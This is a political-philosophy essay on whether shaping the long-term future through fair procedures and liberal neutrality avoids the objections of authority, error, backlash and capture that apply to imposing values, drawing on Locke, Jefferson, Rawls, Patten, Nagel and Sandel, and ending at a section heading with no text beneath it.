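# Does Steering by Fair Procedure Escape the Objections to Imposing Values?

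## What does steering by procedure mean, and what is it meant to avoid?

Steering by procedure means trying to influence the distant future by shaping how later generations make decisions, without choosing what they decide. For example, the founder of a state might write only an elected assembly, a four-year term and a rule for counting votes into its constitution, and leave religion to the people who come after. A founder who instead writes in a creed, giving the state a religion that its schools teach, is trying to settle what later generations will value.

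Constitutional lawyers know the contrast from the "dead hand problem", the question of why people long dead should govern the living. The legal scholar Dorf, writing in the *George Washington Law Review*, finds ground rules such as terms of office easy to justify, because their benefits readily outweigh their drawbacks. Entrenched rights, which later majorities can hardly change, need more defence. One standard defence, which Dorf takes from Justice Antonin Scalia, is that societies may "rot" over time, so a prudent founder secures a society's best values early. The creed-writer makes the same argument, and it has some merit, since someone who is sure that slavery is wrong has an obvious reason not to leave the matter open.

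Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is among the key moral priorities of our time, extends the question from single constitutions to the whole human future. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) explain that institutions should interest anyone with this aim because they affect a great many people and tend to persist, constraining choices long after their makers have gone. This persistence also gives everyone else a reason to worry about who is steering.

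### Four objections to imposing values

The complaint about authority is that nobody gave the steerer the right to steer. In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take its fruits but do not own it. He thought generations relate to each other as independent nations do. He calculated from a French mortality table that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and eight months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, he argued, the majority that made a constitution no longer exists, and continuing to enforce it is "an act of force, and not of right".

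A century earlier, John Locke's *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689) made a similar complaint about rulers who impose a religion. Locke argued that people cannot believe on command, so they cannot consent to a ruler taking charge of their souls. Future people are in an even worse position, since they cannot consent to anything present governments do.

Ludvig Beckman, whose argument Schmidt and Barrett report, replies that present governments do not rule future people at all, because future people can repeal the laws they inherit. Jefferson had already answered that a power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only if the majority could always enact its will, which it cannot do under any form of government. Madison argued instead, as the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises, that the living owe a debt to the dead for the improvements they inherited and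 benefit from, including the Constitution. This supports founders who left something good, but it leaves open who should judge whether it was good.

Jefferson's argument is also a problem for the founder with the assembly. He did not distinguish between creeds and procedures, so on his account the four-year term lapses after 19 years along with everything else. It would take a further argument to show that procedures escape the complaint about authority.

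A different worry is that the steerer is probably wrong. Locke observed that princes disagree about religion as much as they do about their worldly interests. If each imposes his own religion, at most one country has the truth, and people in the others must follow their rulers to destruction. The philosopher William MacAskill makes the same point about secular ideals in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, an essay for the research group Forethought. He writes that people since Plato's *Republic* have drawn up perfect societies that look dystopian to their descendants, and he sees no reason to expect better of ours. This kind of error is more serious than ordinary errors, which get corrected, because it could lead to lock-in, where values or institutions become nearly impossible to change. *On the prospects of longtermism*, a reply to MacAskill's book *What We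 Owe the Future*, adds that the accidental effects of people's actions are more likely to be bad than good, because harming is easier than benefiting.

Steering by procedure is also meant to avoid backlash. Locke blamed the religious wars of Christendom on the refusal to tolerate differences of opinion, not on the differences themselves. He argued that if a state denied ordinary civil rights to people with black hair or grey eyes, they would soon band together and become as dangerous to the magistrate as any sect. Locke was arguing for toleration and did not compare tolerant states with intolerant ones, so his history is weaker evidence than he wanted it to be. Still, the mechanism is plausible. When the whole future is at stake, backlash may begin before any values are imposed, because rivals who see one party about to fix everyone's values have a reason to stop it or to fix them first.

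Capture is the danger that a group gains control of the steerer's tools and uses them for its own ends. Locke argued that if a magistrate has the power to suppress an idolatrous church, another magistrate could use the same power to ruin an orthodox one. If Geneva may root out by force the religion it thinks idolatrous, a neighbouring prince may by the same rule oppress the reformed religion, since every prince is orthodox to himself. This can happen even if the steerer was right about values and met no resistance, because someone else can take over the office after him.

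Error, backlash and capture can each make an attempt to improve the future's values backfire, meaning that it leaves things worse by the steerer's own standards. This is less obvious for error than for the other two, because a steerer whose mistaken creed lasts forever has, in one sense, got what he wanted. But most people who hold a creed hold it because they think it is true, and they want the future to go well more than they want it to go their way. By that standard a permanent mistake is a failure, except to someone who wanted his creed to prevail whether or not it was true.

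The objection about authority is moral, and it stands even if the plan works. If the creed is true, nobody rebels, and honest people run the schools for a thousand years, the pupils can still object that nobody asked them. Locke imagined two rival churches in Constantinople, one Arminian and one Calvinist, and held that even if someone could show which was right, that church would gain no right to destroy the other.

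The objections about backfire and authority need different answers. Backfire is a matter of odds, so a steerer with better evidence or a more secure position can try to reduce the risk. Better odds don't answer the complaint about authority, and more durable success may make it worse, since it binds more people for longer. Ross Mittiga argues, however, that legitimacy becomes less demanding when the stakes are high enough, as in an emergency, and a longtermist might try to extend his argument to the far future. Schmidt and Barrett expect most theorists to resist, since few believe that a state can make itself legitimate by doing enough good.

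### Three forms of the procedural reply

One way to avoid imposing values is to let people argue under rules that give everyone a hearing. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire, whom Joshua Cohen quotes in *Pluralism and Proceduralism* (1994), thought that people who will never agree about justice can still agree on a fair way to settle disputes: "Outcomes are by their nature open to dispute, but processes need not be." Those who favour fair deliberation say it answers the complaint about authority, because the people who must live with a decision take part in making it. They also expect less backlash from losers who have had their say, and fewer errors if discussion exposes bad arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on justice cites psychological studies that give some support to the claim about backlash, since many people in them cared more about fair treatment by an institution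 than about the outcome they received.

Liberal neutrality is the doctrine that the state should not take sides among conceptions of the good, which are people's or traditions' views of what makes a life worth living, though "taking sides" has several senses. The opposing doctrine, perfectionism, says the state may promote good ways of life and discourage bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that perfectionists consider some activities and relationships good in themselves, whether or not anyone desires them. The liberal philosopher John Rawls wrote his later work for societies in which disagreement among reasonable people about religion and philosophy is, in the words of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, "effectively permanent". Neutrality mainly answers the complaints about authority and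 backlash, because a neutral state gives reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept and sets up no official creed for others to fight. Its defenders can also borrow Locke's point about capture, that if the state has no power over belief, no one can gain that power by capturing the state. They have less to say about error, except that the state has not committed everyone to a single view.

More recent proposals aim to keep the future open. MacAskill recommends aiming first for viatopia, a kind of halfway society that is "on track for a near-best future" even if nobody yet knows what such a future would look like. One candidate is the long reflection, a safe period in which humanity works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, as Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines it, an extremely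 advanced AI would do what people would agree on wanting if they knew more and thought better. These proposals mainly aim to avoid error by not committing society to a destination that could be wrong. Leaving the choice to later people, or to what present people would want on reflection, is also supposed to meet the complaint about authority. To prevent capture, MacAskill wants the open structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, which is itself a modest lock-in.

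### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice

All these proposals rely on a procedure to justify whatever outcome it produces. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished three ways a procedure can do this.

Several people want to divide a cake equally. One of them cuts it and takes the piece left after the others have chosen. He cuts equally because that secures him the largest piece he can hope to get. This is an example of perfect procedural justice, in which a standard for the right result (here, equal shares) exists before the procedure, and the procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls thought such cases were rare where anything important is at stake.

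A criminal trial also has a prior standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no set of rules guarantees this, and a court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent man. Rawls calls this imperfect procedural justice.

Fair gambling is an example of pure procedural justice, the only one of the three kinds that needs no independent standard of a good result. Suppose four people start with 100 coins each and make a series of bets. The bets are fair if each has an expected gain of zero, everyone enters freely and nobody cheats. If the bets are fair, any final division of the 400 coins is as fair as any other, even if one player ends up with all of them.

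Pure procedural justice requires that the players actually make the bets and that the circumstances be fair. A man who takes all 400 coins cannot defend himself by pointing out that he might have won them. When Rawls extends the idea to the distribution of income in a whole society, he requires a just constitution, just economic arrangements and fair equality of opportunity, and even then he trusts the outcome only "within a certain range".

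Someone who picks a procedure for steering the future because it tends to lead somewhere good needs some idea of what a good outcome would be, just as people who design trials need some idea of what a correct verdict would be. The case for viatopia depends on outcomes by definition, since "on track for a near-best future" refers to a result. So does the case for deliberation, when its defenders recommend it because better arguments win. These proposals may face a harder problem than a court does. A jury does not know in advance who committed the crime, but it knows what guilt is. People who design a procedure for finding out what is valuable may not know what value is, and it is then hard to see how they could tell a reliable procedure from an unreliable one.

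A steerer who falls back on the pure kind of procedure avoids that difficulty, but he has no ground for objecting to anything the procedure produces. If a properly conducted vote restores slavery, he must either accept the result or rule it out, and to rule it out he needs a standard independent of the procedure.

### The counter-thesis

Critics of the procedural reply make two claims: that every procedure embeds values, and that people can contest or capture any procedure.

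The claim about values bears most directly on authority, because a steerer who hides his values in the rules has still imposed them. Michael Walzer states the claim in *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981): "No procedural arrangement can be defended except by some substantive argument". Even the gamblers need a reason to count zero-expectation bets as fair, and a player who thinks gambling is sinful will not accept it. Locke's rule of toleration, for example, looked even-handed because it required the law to permit in church whatever it permits in ordinary life. Yet Locke refused toleration to atheists, on the ground that promises and oaths have no hold on them, and to those who would not accept and teach the duty of toleration. He regarded both requirements as conditions of civil society, but an atheist in 1689 would have seen the requirement to believe in God as a religious test.

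Cohen argues against Hampshire that procedural and substantive values are inseparable, so if people with different moral outlooks can agree on democratic procedures, they can also agree on some matters of substance. He adds that this point favours no single political philosophy. A nihilist can accept it and conclude that moral disagreement defeats both kinds of consensus. A communitarian, for whom standards of justice grow out of particular communities, can accept it and resist the disagreement. Cohen thinks that both kinds of consensus can survive. So the presence of values in every procedure does not by itself make the assembly as open to objection as the creed. That depends on which values they are and how many people could share them.

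The claim that procedures can be contested and captured threatens the promise that they will keep the peace and stay out of partisan hands. American securities law offers an example. Solum's *Procedural Justice* describes how the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 changed what investors must put in a complaint when they sue for fraud. The general federal rule asks for a short and plain statement of the claim. Under the Act, when a claim depends on the defendant's state of mind, investors must state particular facts that give rise to "a strong inference" that the defendant had that state of mind. This does not change what counts as fraud, but Leslie Kelleher, whom Solum quotes, concluded that it was designed to favour defendants, and that its partisan sponsors had bypassed the committee that normally drafts such rules and gone straight to Congress. The sponsors understood that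 the rules of a lawsuit can do much to decide who wins it, although "capture" may be too strong a word, since an elected legislature passed the Act.

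## In what senses can a state or procedure be neutral?

The American securities law of 1995 was neutral in the sense that it set one rule for every investor who sued for fraud. Kelleher objected to its purpose, and an investor who lost a good case because of it might object to its results. A rule can be neutral in its treatment of people, its purpose, or its results without being neutral in all three, and philosophers who debate whether the state should be neutral have often had different senses in mind. Tahzib (2019), in *Essays on Neutrality, Perfectionism, and Public Reason Liberalism*, quotes Richard Arneson's complaint that what some authors defend as neutrality is not what others attack.

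### Effects, aims, justifications and treatment

In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten sorts tests of neutrality by what they apply to. A state adopts a policy with certain intentions, and the policy has certain expected effects. A demand for neutrality can apply to the intentions, the policy itself or the effects.

A policy has neutrality of effects if, measured from a stated baseline, it does not make any conception of the good more or less successful than another. A state that has helped one conception can restore neutrality by helping its rivals to the same degree. Success can mean popularity (how many people hold a conception) or what Patten calls realizability (how easily they can live by it).

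Hardly anyone defends neutrality of effects. Will Kymlicka pointed out that even the basic liberties have unequal effects, since dull and unpopular ways of life would keep more followers if the law stopped people from leaving them. Rawls abandoned neutrality of effects as impracticable. Steven Wall, a perfectionist, writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* that neutralists usually mention it only to set it aside, and he has argued elsewhere that they do so too quickly.

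Another problem is choosing the baseline for judging neutrality. Tahzib gives the example of Britain, where roughly 60% of the population is Christian and 2% is Hindu. If the baseline is equality, the state apparently ought to even out the numbers, which is absurd. If the baseline is the present proportions, the state must preserve any advantage one religion gained because earlier governments favoured it.

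Two further senses of neutrality depend on intentions. A policy has neutrality of aim if the state does not adopt it in order to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It has neutrality of justification if the basic reason for it does not rest on a judgment about the worth of any conception of the good. The two usually go together, but a policy can have one without the other. Councillors might refuse to fund any church because they think religion is worthless, without wanting any church to shrink. Their refusal would be neutral in aim but not in justification.

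Most neutralists now defend neutrality of justification, and Tahzib counts Ronald Dworkin, Bruce Ackerman, Charles Larmore and Rawls among them. One version requires officials to give a neutral reason in public. A looser version requires only that a good neutral reason exist, even if nobody ever gave it. Harry Brighouse and Matthew Kramer defend neutrality of aim. George Sher asked how the legitimacy of an old law could depend on the thoughts of long-dead legislators. Kramer replied that people can work out a law's aim from its text, its makers' public statements and the circumstances, as courts do. That reply matters to a founder who wants to steer by procedure, because later generations will have to judge his aims from his text and perhaps some speeches.

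Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires the state to help or hinder rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the results. In one of his examples, a local authority opens a field to any group that signs up to play a team sport. Many residents want softball and only a handful want cricket, so the cricketers never find enough players for a match. The authority still treats both groups equally because it gives them the same permission, although softball gains far more from it. A state can also treat conceptions equally by staying out of the matter, as when it separates itself from every church. It can offer services that nearly everyone values, such as a fire brigade that protects a synagogue as readily as any other building. Or it can provide something comparable for each group, such as a skating rink for some residents and squash courts for others.

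None of these senses covers every conception of the good. Neutralists do not ask the state to be neutral towards a way of life that requires its followers to violate other people's rights. Patten excludes conceptions hostile to other people's self-determination, because he bases neutrality on the value of a fair opportunity to live by one's own values. He does not claim that this value is itself neutral.

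### An established church that keeps order

Patten added neutrality of treatment because he thought the senses based on intention counted too many policies as neutral. Suppose legislators have no opinion on whether the majority's religion is true. They make it the official religion because they expect citizens to respect a state that shares their faith, and so to obey it more readily. Their aim is an effective state, and they justify the policy by the value of having one. Patten argues that the policy is therefore neutral in aim and in justification, even though the state plainly favours one religion.

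Kramer tries to defend neutrality of aim by applying it to means as well as ends. In his imaginary country of Convivia, officials establish Buddhism to promote civic peace. Peace is a neutral end, but Kramer says the officials have deliberately raised one religion above others to achieve it. Tahzib objects that people can intend a means without intending everything it causes. Legislators who order prayers in schools to promote social stability might put a generation of pupils off religion, and this would not frustrate anything they intended.

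Whether Kramer's reply succeeds depends on how the policy is supposed to work. In Tahzib's version, the officials of Convivia expect the spread of Buddhist belief to bring peace. They therefore intend Buddhism to gain followers, and Kramer can say that they violate neutrality of aim. Patten's legislators want to use the authority that the majority's religion already has, and they would be content if its membership never changed. Kramer's reply therefore fails against Patten's case, unless official status itself counts as a kind of success.

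Real states do similar things without establishing a church. Tahzib mentions official languages, national holidays and school curricula, which governments often adopt for social cohesion but which still promote a particular national culture.

The established church violates neutrality of treatment, because one religion receives something the others do not. It is less clear whether purely symbolic favours violate it. Tahzib reports an objection from Cordelli, who points to the crucifixes in Italian courtrooms and the chaplain who opens sessions of the United States Senate with a prayer. These favour Christianity but hardly reduce anyone's opportunity to live as they choose, which is what Patten's defence of neutrality is about. Patten replies that fairness also requires fair access to the state's symbols. Tahzib thinks this goes too far, because if a public Christmas tree reduces the opportunities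 of non-Christians, an advertisement for National Health Service jobs must reduce the opportunities of people who want other careers. The comparison is not very convincing. Few people think their standing as citizens depends on whether the state admires their career, but members of a minority religion may well think this about their faith.

### A town with two faiths

A hypothetical town has 900 members of one faith and 100 of another. The council wants to help both build places of worship, each of which costs $300 and holds 300 people. The larger faith needs three buildings to seat everyone, and the smaller needs one.

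The council decides to pay each faith one dollar per member. The larger faith receives $900 and builds all three of its buildings. The smaller faith receives $100, a third of what it needs, so its members must contribute $2 each or go without a building. The council has treated every worshipper alike, but its money fully pays for a place of worship for only one faith. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

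| Rule | Larger faith gets | Smaller faith gets | Equal per member? | Equal per faith? | Who has a seat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dollar per member | $900 | $100 | Yes | No | All of the larger faith, none of the smaller |
| Equal sums per faith | $500 | $500 | No | Yes | A third of the larger faith, all of the smaller |
| Enough to seat everyone | $900 | $300 | No | No | Everyone |
| No funding | $0 | $0 | Yes | Yes | Only those who pay for their own buildings |

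If each faith gets the same sum, each can put up one building and have $200 left over, but the sum comes to $5 for each member of the smaller faith and about 56 cents for each member of the larger one. Equal sums per faith and equal sums per person both have some claim to be equal treatment. Patten illustrates his idea with a philanthropist who gives two worthy projects the same amount of money, which suggests equal sums per faith. But he cares about neutrality because he thinks each person should have a fair opportunity to live by his or her own values, which suggests equal sums per person.

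Seating everyone comes closest to neutrality of effects, at least if success means having somewhere to worship. The council must then pay three times as much for each member of the smaller faith. If it also called this equal treatment, because it promises each worshipper a seat instead of a dollar, it would be measuring treatment by results. Patten admits that his sense of neutrality becomes the same as neutrality of effects unless there is a separate way to measure what the state puts in.

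If the council pays nothing, it treats the faiths equally on either count, but whether the effects are neutral depends on the comparison. Members of the larger faith can seat themselves for $1 each, while members of the smaller faith must pay $3 each for a hall they will never fill. Paying nothing therefore favours the larger faith compared with a town where everyone can worship at the same cost. If the baseline is a town that has never given grants, paying nothing changes nothing and is neutral by definition. Even a grant of $1 per member has equal effects on cost by that second comparison, because it saves every worshipper $1.

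If the money would come from taxes, funding neither faith also spares residents outside both faiths from paying for buildings they do not want. Patten objects on the same grounds to a town that taxes everyone to build a lacrosse facility.

Whether the council is neutral in aim and in justification depends on its reasons, which can't be inferred from the sums it gives. If the councillors chose one dollar per member in order to treat residents alike, the policy is neutral in both senses. If they belong to the larger faith and chose it so that their rivals would get no building, they have violated neutrality of aim. If they chose it because they think the more popular faith is the truer one, they have violated neutrality of justification.

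### The perfectionist case against neutrality

Perfectionists reject neutrality as a general rule for the state, but they need not want the state to promote a single complete way of life. Lowry (2011) observes in *Perfectionism for Neutralists* that few of them, if any, now do. Joseph Raz, perhaps the best-known perfectionist, thinks there are many good ways of life that no one person could combine.

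Raz wrote that strict neutrality, by ruling out state support, would threaten the survival of "many cherished aspects of our culture". An opera company needs trained singers, an orchestra and a hall, and if all of these disappear, people born later cannot decide to go to the opera. This is awkward for anyone who favours neutrality as a way to keep the future open, because a state that refuses to take sides may leave later generations with fewer good things to choose from.

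Raz bases the case for support partly on autonomy, which he thinks requires an adequate range of valuable options. Patten replies that large liberal societies offer thousands of options, and he quotes a later essay in which Raz supposes that just about all societies have an adequate range. This answers the argument from autonomy, but not someone who cares about opera in particular. Patten concedes that if a small subsidy would save opera from vanishing, the state may on balance be right to pay it, even though doing so would be a little unfair.

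Arneson presses this kind of case in *Liberal Neutrality on the Good: An Autopsy* (2003). He imagines a state that spends a windfall on opera, at no cost to taxpayers. It is hard to say whom this wrongs. Patten suggests that it wrongs fans of musicals, who may face higher ticket prices and worse shows as audiences move to the opera. But they would suffer the same loss if the opera company hired a better tenor, and nobody would call that an injustice.

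Sher argues that the state cannot avoid influencing how people live. Every set of laws gives people incentives and shapes what they want in ways that bypass their reasoning, so a government takes away no more autonomy by doing this on purpose than by accident. Dworkin, whom Wall quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepted that nobody escapes the influence of other people's ideas about how to live, but he thought it mattered whether that influence grew out of millions of free choices or came from a majority imposing its decisions. Sher may be right about autonomy without answering the objection about authority. Only someone whom an official influences on purpose can ask what gave the official the right to do so, even though someone whom the laws influence by accident may end up in the same place.

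Patten's main objection to perfectionism is that it is unfair to the people it fails to improve. Suppose the town gives no grants but runs a campaign to persuade the 100 members of the smaller faith to join the larger one, which really is better. The campaign wins over 40 of them. The other 60 gain nothing and must now pay $5 each for a building that would have cost them $3 each. Patten expects most perfectionist policies to leave some people worse off in this way, because governments can change people's preferences only slowly. He treats this as a weighty reason against such policies, but one that a strong enough benefit could outweigh.

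### Respect and reasonable disagreement

Many neutralists appeal to respect for persons. According to Larmore, persons are distinctive because they can think and act on the basis of reasons. To respect them, the state must be able to justify its coercive principles to everyone subject to those principles, including people who disagree. Since reasonable people disagree about how to live, the state should argue from common ground and not rely on disputed views of the good life.

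Gerald Gaus drew a much stricter conclusion from similar premises. According to Mang's *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* (2013), Gaus argues that a law is justified only if every rational and reflective citizen has a conclusive reason to accept it. Citizens may all value health and still disagree about whether the pleasure of smoking is worth the risk. Since some of them have no conclusive reason to accept a policy against smoking, Gaus thinks the state may not adopt one.

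Perfectionists answer that a person is distinct from his opinions. Someone with a mistaken view can change his mind, and a state that explains why it thinks another view is better treats him as someone who can reason. Martha Nussbaum replies that religious and ethical doctrines are so deeply a part of people's search for meaning that when the state disparages a doctrine, it suggests that its followers are worth less than other citizens. This seems right about religion but is less persuasive about smoking or a taste for musicals, which few people regard as part of who they are.

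Wall also asks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy how carefully people must have reasoned before the state owes their views this respect. If they must be alert to new evidence and revise their beliefs accordingly, many views that people hold will not qualify, and the state may discourage those views. If any sincere search for meaning is enough, astrology qualifies, but then it is hard to say the state is respecting people's ability to reason. Perfectionists add that reasonable people disagree about justice too. Neutralists do not think the state insults those who disagree when it enforces a disputed but sound view of justice, so they need to explain why acting on a disputed but sound view of the good does.

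Mang proposes a compromise in which the state may act on modest judgments that reasonable people should accept, such as that friendship is good for most people and addiction to hard drugs is bad for most people. The state should support many valuable ways of life without forcing anyone into them. He admits that the taxes which pay for this are coercive, but defends them on the grounds that they benefit citizens' welfare. Gaus's smoker could still object, since he may agree with all these judgments but deny that acting on them is worth his money.

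Wall's own compromise gives perfectionists a reason to be neutral some of the time. So far as the state promotes the good, it should be neutral in its support for ideals of the good that people in a particular society could live by, that have adherents there, and that reason cannot rank as better or worse than one another. A council that supports one of the town's two faiths must therefore support the other too, unless reason can rank them, in which case Wall's principle allows the council to back the better one.

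This is a sensible rule for a state that can tell which ideals reason is able to rank. It offers little to someone who fears imposing values because he might be wrong, since he would have to trust his judgment on the point he doubts. A confident founder in 1700 would have said that reason ranked his own church first. The principle also protects only ideals that already have adherents, not ways of life that nobody has thought of yet.

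### Which kinds of neutrality can a steerer achieve?

Much of this dispute is about small matters such as grants for opera, on which some neutralists do not require neutrality. Rawls and Brian Barry require it only for a central core of political decisions, which for Rawls means constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice. Clarke (2012), in *Prophylactic Neutrality, Oppression, and the Reverse Pascal's Wager*, explains that on a view like theirs, a democratic government may allow nativity scenes in town squares but may not require its ministers to belong to a state religion. This limit frees a minister of culture from the neutrality requirement more than it frees people who want to steer the distant future by procedure, because those people hope to shape constitutional essentials.

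Founders cannot achieve complete neutrality of effects, and they would struggle even to define it without choosing a disputed baseline. They may still have to care about effects more than an ordinary legislator does. If the smaller faith dies out because it could never afford a building, a later council cannot undo that by changing the grant. Tahzib proposes treating neutrality as a matter of degree that depends on effects, justifications and intentions. A founder could then try to avoid the worst effects, such as the extinction of a way of life, without promising that all ways of life will be equally successful. Tahzib has no general formula for weighing a bad effect against a good reason, and it is hard to see how anyone could derive one.

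Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification are easier to achieve, because founders have some control over their own reasons. A founder who achieves both can honestly tell later generations that he did not use his position to spread his creed, which partly answers the complaint about authority. It does much less to prevent backlash, because members of a minority faith can see the established church and may not believe what the legislators say about their motives. Neutral reasons also do not protect anyone from error, since a rule adopted for the sake of public order can still drive out the way of life that was right.

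Neutrality of treatment is also achievable, and anyone can check it by reading the rules, so it is probably the most useful of the four against backlash. But people first have to agree on what to count. In the town, the choice between counting worshippers and counting faiths shifts $400 from one faith to the other, so each has a reason to prefer the count that favours it. A founder who picks one has taken a side in that argument, even if he has no opinion about either religion. Equal sums per faith also leave out any faith that the council has not yet recognised. The sign-up sheet for the playing field does better here, because people could use it for a newly invented sport on the same terms as softball.

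## Do liberal procedures assume a liberal view of the good life?

The sign-up sheet for the playing field is open to every sport, but it does not suit every resident. Suppose one resident wants the field for an annual festival in which the whole town takes part. Unlike the cricketers, who lacked only numbers, she needs her neighbours to share her view of what the town is for, and booking the field cannot bring that about.

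Critics of liberalism have made a similar complaint about its best-known procedure, the one John Rawls devised for choosing principles of justice. Some claim only that the procedure assumes liberal values. Others claim that those values are mistaken, which requires a separate argument, since the values a procedure assumes may be correct.

### The original position

Rawls wanted principles for a society's main institutions that would not depend on anyone's bargaining power or religion. He imagined a meeting, the original position, at which parties choose the principles on behalf of the people who will live under them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the parties know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, and that they all have certain fundamental interests. Behind a "veil of ignorance", they do not know whether they are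 rich or talented, what they believe about the good life, or which generation they belong to. They therefore cannot tilt the principles in their own favour.

But parties who do not know what they want cannot tell which principles would serve them. Rawls therefore had them seek primary goods, which he thought useful for nearly any plan of life. These goods are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect.

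The parties then choose from a list of conceptions of justice taken from the history of philosophy. Suppose they had to choose between two societies, each with three classes of equal size. Yearly incomes are $10,000, $50,000 and $120,000 in the first, and $30,000, $45,000 and $60,000 in the second. A party who expected an equal chance of landing in each class, and who wanted the highest expected income, would choose the first society, where the average is $60,000, compared with $45,000 in the second. Rawls thought it more rational to look at the worst position one might occupy, and so to choose the second, where the poorest class has $30,000. Farrelly (2004) explains in *Contemporary Political Theory* that the economist John Harsanyi doubted that such caution was rational.

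Reasoning this way, Rawls arrived at two principles. The first, which takes priority, is that everyone has the same basic liberties. The second is that social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and are to the greatest benefit of the worst-off.

The original position is a hypothetical agreement that nobody has actually made. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract binds no one, much as a man with 400 coins doesn't become entitled to them by showing that he might have won them. The original position can still serve as an argument that the principles chosen in it are fair because they were chosen under fair conditions, but that argument depends on whether the conditions are in fact fair.

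### Nagel on primary goods

In a review published the same year, the philosopher Thomas Nagel denied that the conditions were fair to everyone. He argued that primary goods help people with many different plans but are less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of society, such as one united by a religion. Patten quotes Nagel's charge that Rawls had assumed a liberal, individualistic view on which the best anyone can wish for is "the unimpeded pursuit of his own path", within the limits of other people's rights. Adina Schwartz similarly argued that a socialist who believes people live better with fewer possessions might find, once the veil is lifted, that his representative had asked for more wealth.

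In a farming community that holds its land in common, the freedom to leave is valuable to a member who would like to become a trader. It is worth little to a member whose only hope is that the community will last, and everyone else's freedom to leave threatens that hope. The parties behind Rawls's veil of ignorance do not know which of these people they represent, yet he has them rank liberty first whichever it is.

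Will Kymlicka argues, in an essay that Farrelly reprints in part, that liberal neutrality is not too individualistic about the content of people's ends, because shared projects need resources and liberties as much as private ones do. The farmers can pool their incomes to buy land, and freedom of association lets them live on it together. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks primary goods are useful only to the selfish. It does not give the woman in the town her festival, because her plan requires other people to take part whether or not they want to. A procedure that served her plan as well as it serves softball would have to force them to join in.

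Rawls added that people are responsible for the cost of their ends. Champagne drinkers get less satisfaction than beer drinkers from the same income, but they have no claim to a subsidy, because people can adjust their tastes to what they can expect to afford. This argument is persuasive about champagne but harder to apply to the town's smaller faith, whose 100 members must pay $3 each for a hall when members of the larger faith pay $1. Members of the smaller faith could adjust to the price only by treating their religion as a taste.

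Patten accepts that neutrality rests on a value that is not neutral, but he doesn't think this is a problem. He defends "downstream neutrality", which a state adopts within limits for the sake of some further value. The United States might stay neutral in a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Its neutrality would be real even though its motive was not neutral. Similarly, the framers of a constitution might protect all opinions equally because they think open debate brings out the truth. Nagel's objection damages theorists who claim to be neutral about all values, but Patten does not claim this.

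Nagel showed that the original position assumes a value, roughly that people may follow their own plans but may not enlist others by force. He did not show that this value is wrong, and his later work is sympathetic to it. In *Rawls and Liberalism*, he traces the liberal tradition to the idea, found in Locke and Kant, that each individual is morally sovereign. In *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy*, he considers the suspicion that liberal impartiality is a sham, a campaign "against religion and in favor of sex, roughly". He answers that liberals mean to justify religious toleration to the devout as well as to sceptics. Their success depends on whether the devout can accept the reasons.

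### Sandel on the unencumbered self

The political philosopher Michael Sandel objected more to the kind of person the parties represent than to the goods they want. A party behind the veil knows nothing of his religion, family or country and can still make a rational choice. In Sandel's view, this makes sense only for an "unencumbered self", someone who stands at a distance from everything he values and would be the same person without it. Such a person can join associations but cannot belong to a community that partly makes him who he is, because he has no ties he did not choose. In the 1984 essay that Farrelly reprints, Sandel argued that real people are not like this, and that a person incapable of such ties would be "without moral depth".

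Sandel also argued that Rawls's theory needs ties between people that it leaves out. Rawls treats talents as a common asset, since nobody deserves to be born with them, and wants the lucky to share what they earn. Sandel was willing to grant that a singer does not deserve her voice, but he argued that this does not give her fellow citizens a claim on it, because it is equally accidental that she was born among them. To have a claim, they need some prior tie to her. Rawls could reply that the tie is cooperation, since she could not earn a living from her voice without people who build concert halls and keep the trains running. That reply does not cover people who cannot cooperate with her, such as those not yet born, and Rawls needed a separate principle to settle how much each generation should save for the next.

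The charge about the self rests largely on Rawls's remark that "the self is prior to the ends which are affirmed by it". Michael Rosen, in *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy*, points out that Rawls wrote this while arguing against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the single dominant end. Rawls meant that people have to decide between possible ends. Elsewhere Rawls wrote that people choose their future desires in light of their present ones, which a self with no desires could not do.

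Kymlicka similarly replies that liberals need only believe that a person can question any particular end, not that she can set aside all her ends at once. A woman can ask whether to leave her church while relying on her loyalty to her family, and ten years later she can question that loyalty in light of something else. Each time, she is comparing one encumbered life with another. Kymlicka and Sandel are closer than their language suggests, because Sandel himself allowed that people can reflect on their history and gain some distance from it, though he called the distance "precarious and provisional".

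Sandel's remaining objection is about value. Someone who protects people's ability to revise their ends thinks that this ability matters, and a community that raises its children never to question the faith does not. So a procedure designed around revisable ends is partial, but to show that it is wrong, Sandel would have to argue that some loyalties are better left unexamined, and he mostly does not. According to Rosen, he endorses individual rights and accepts a pluralist society. He objects to the claim that anyone can justify those rights without a view of the good life. Dagger (1999) warns in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self* that Sandel attacks liberalism so vigorously that he risks undercutting liberal principles he relies on.

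### The procedural republic

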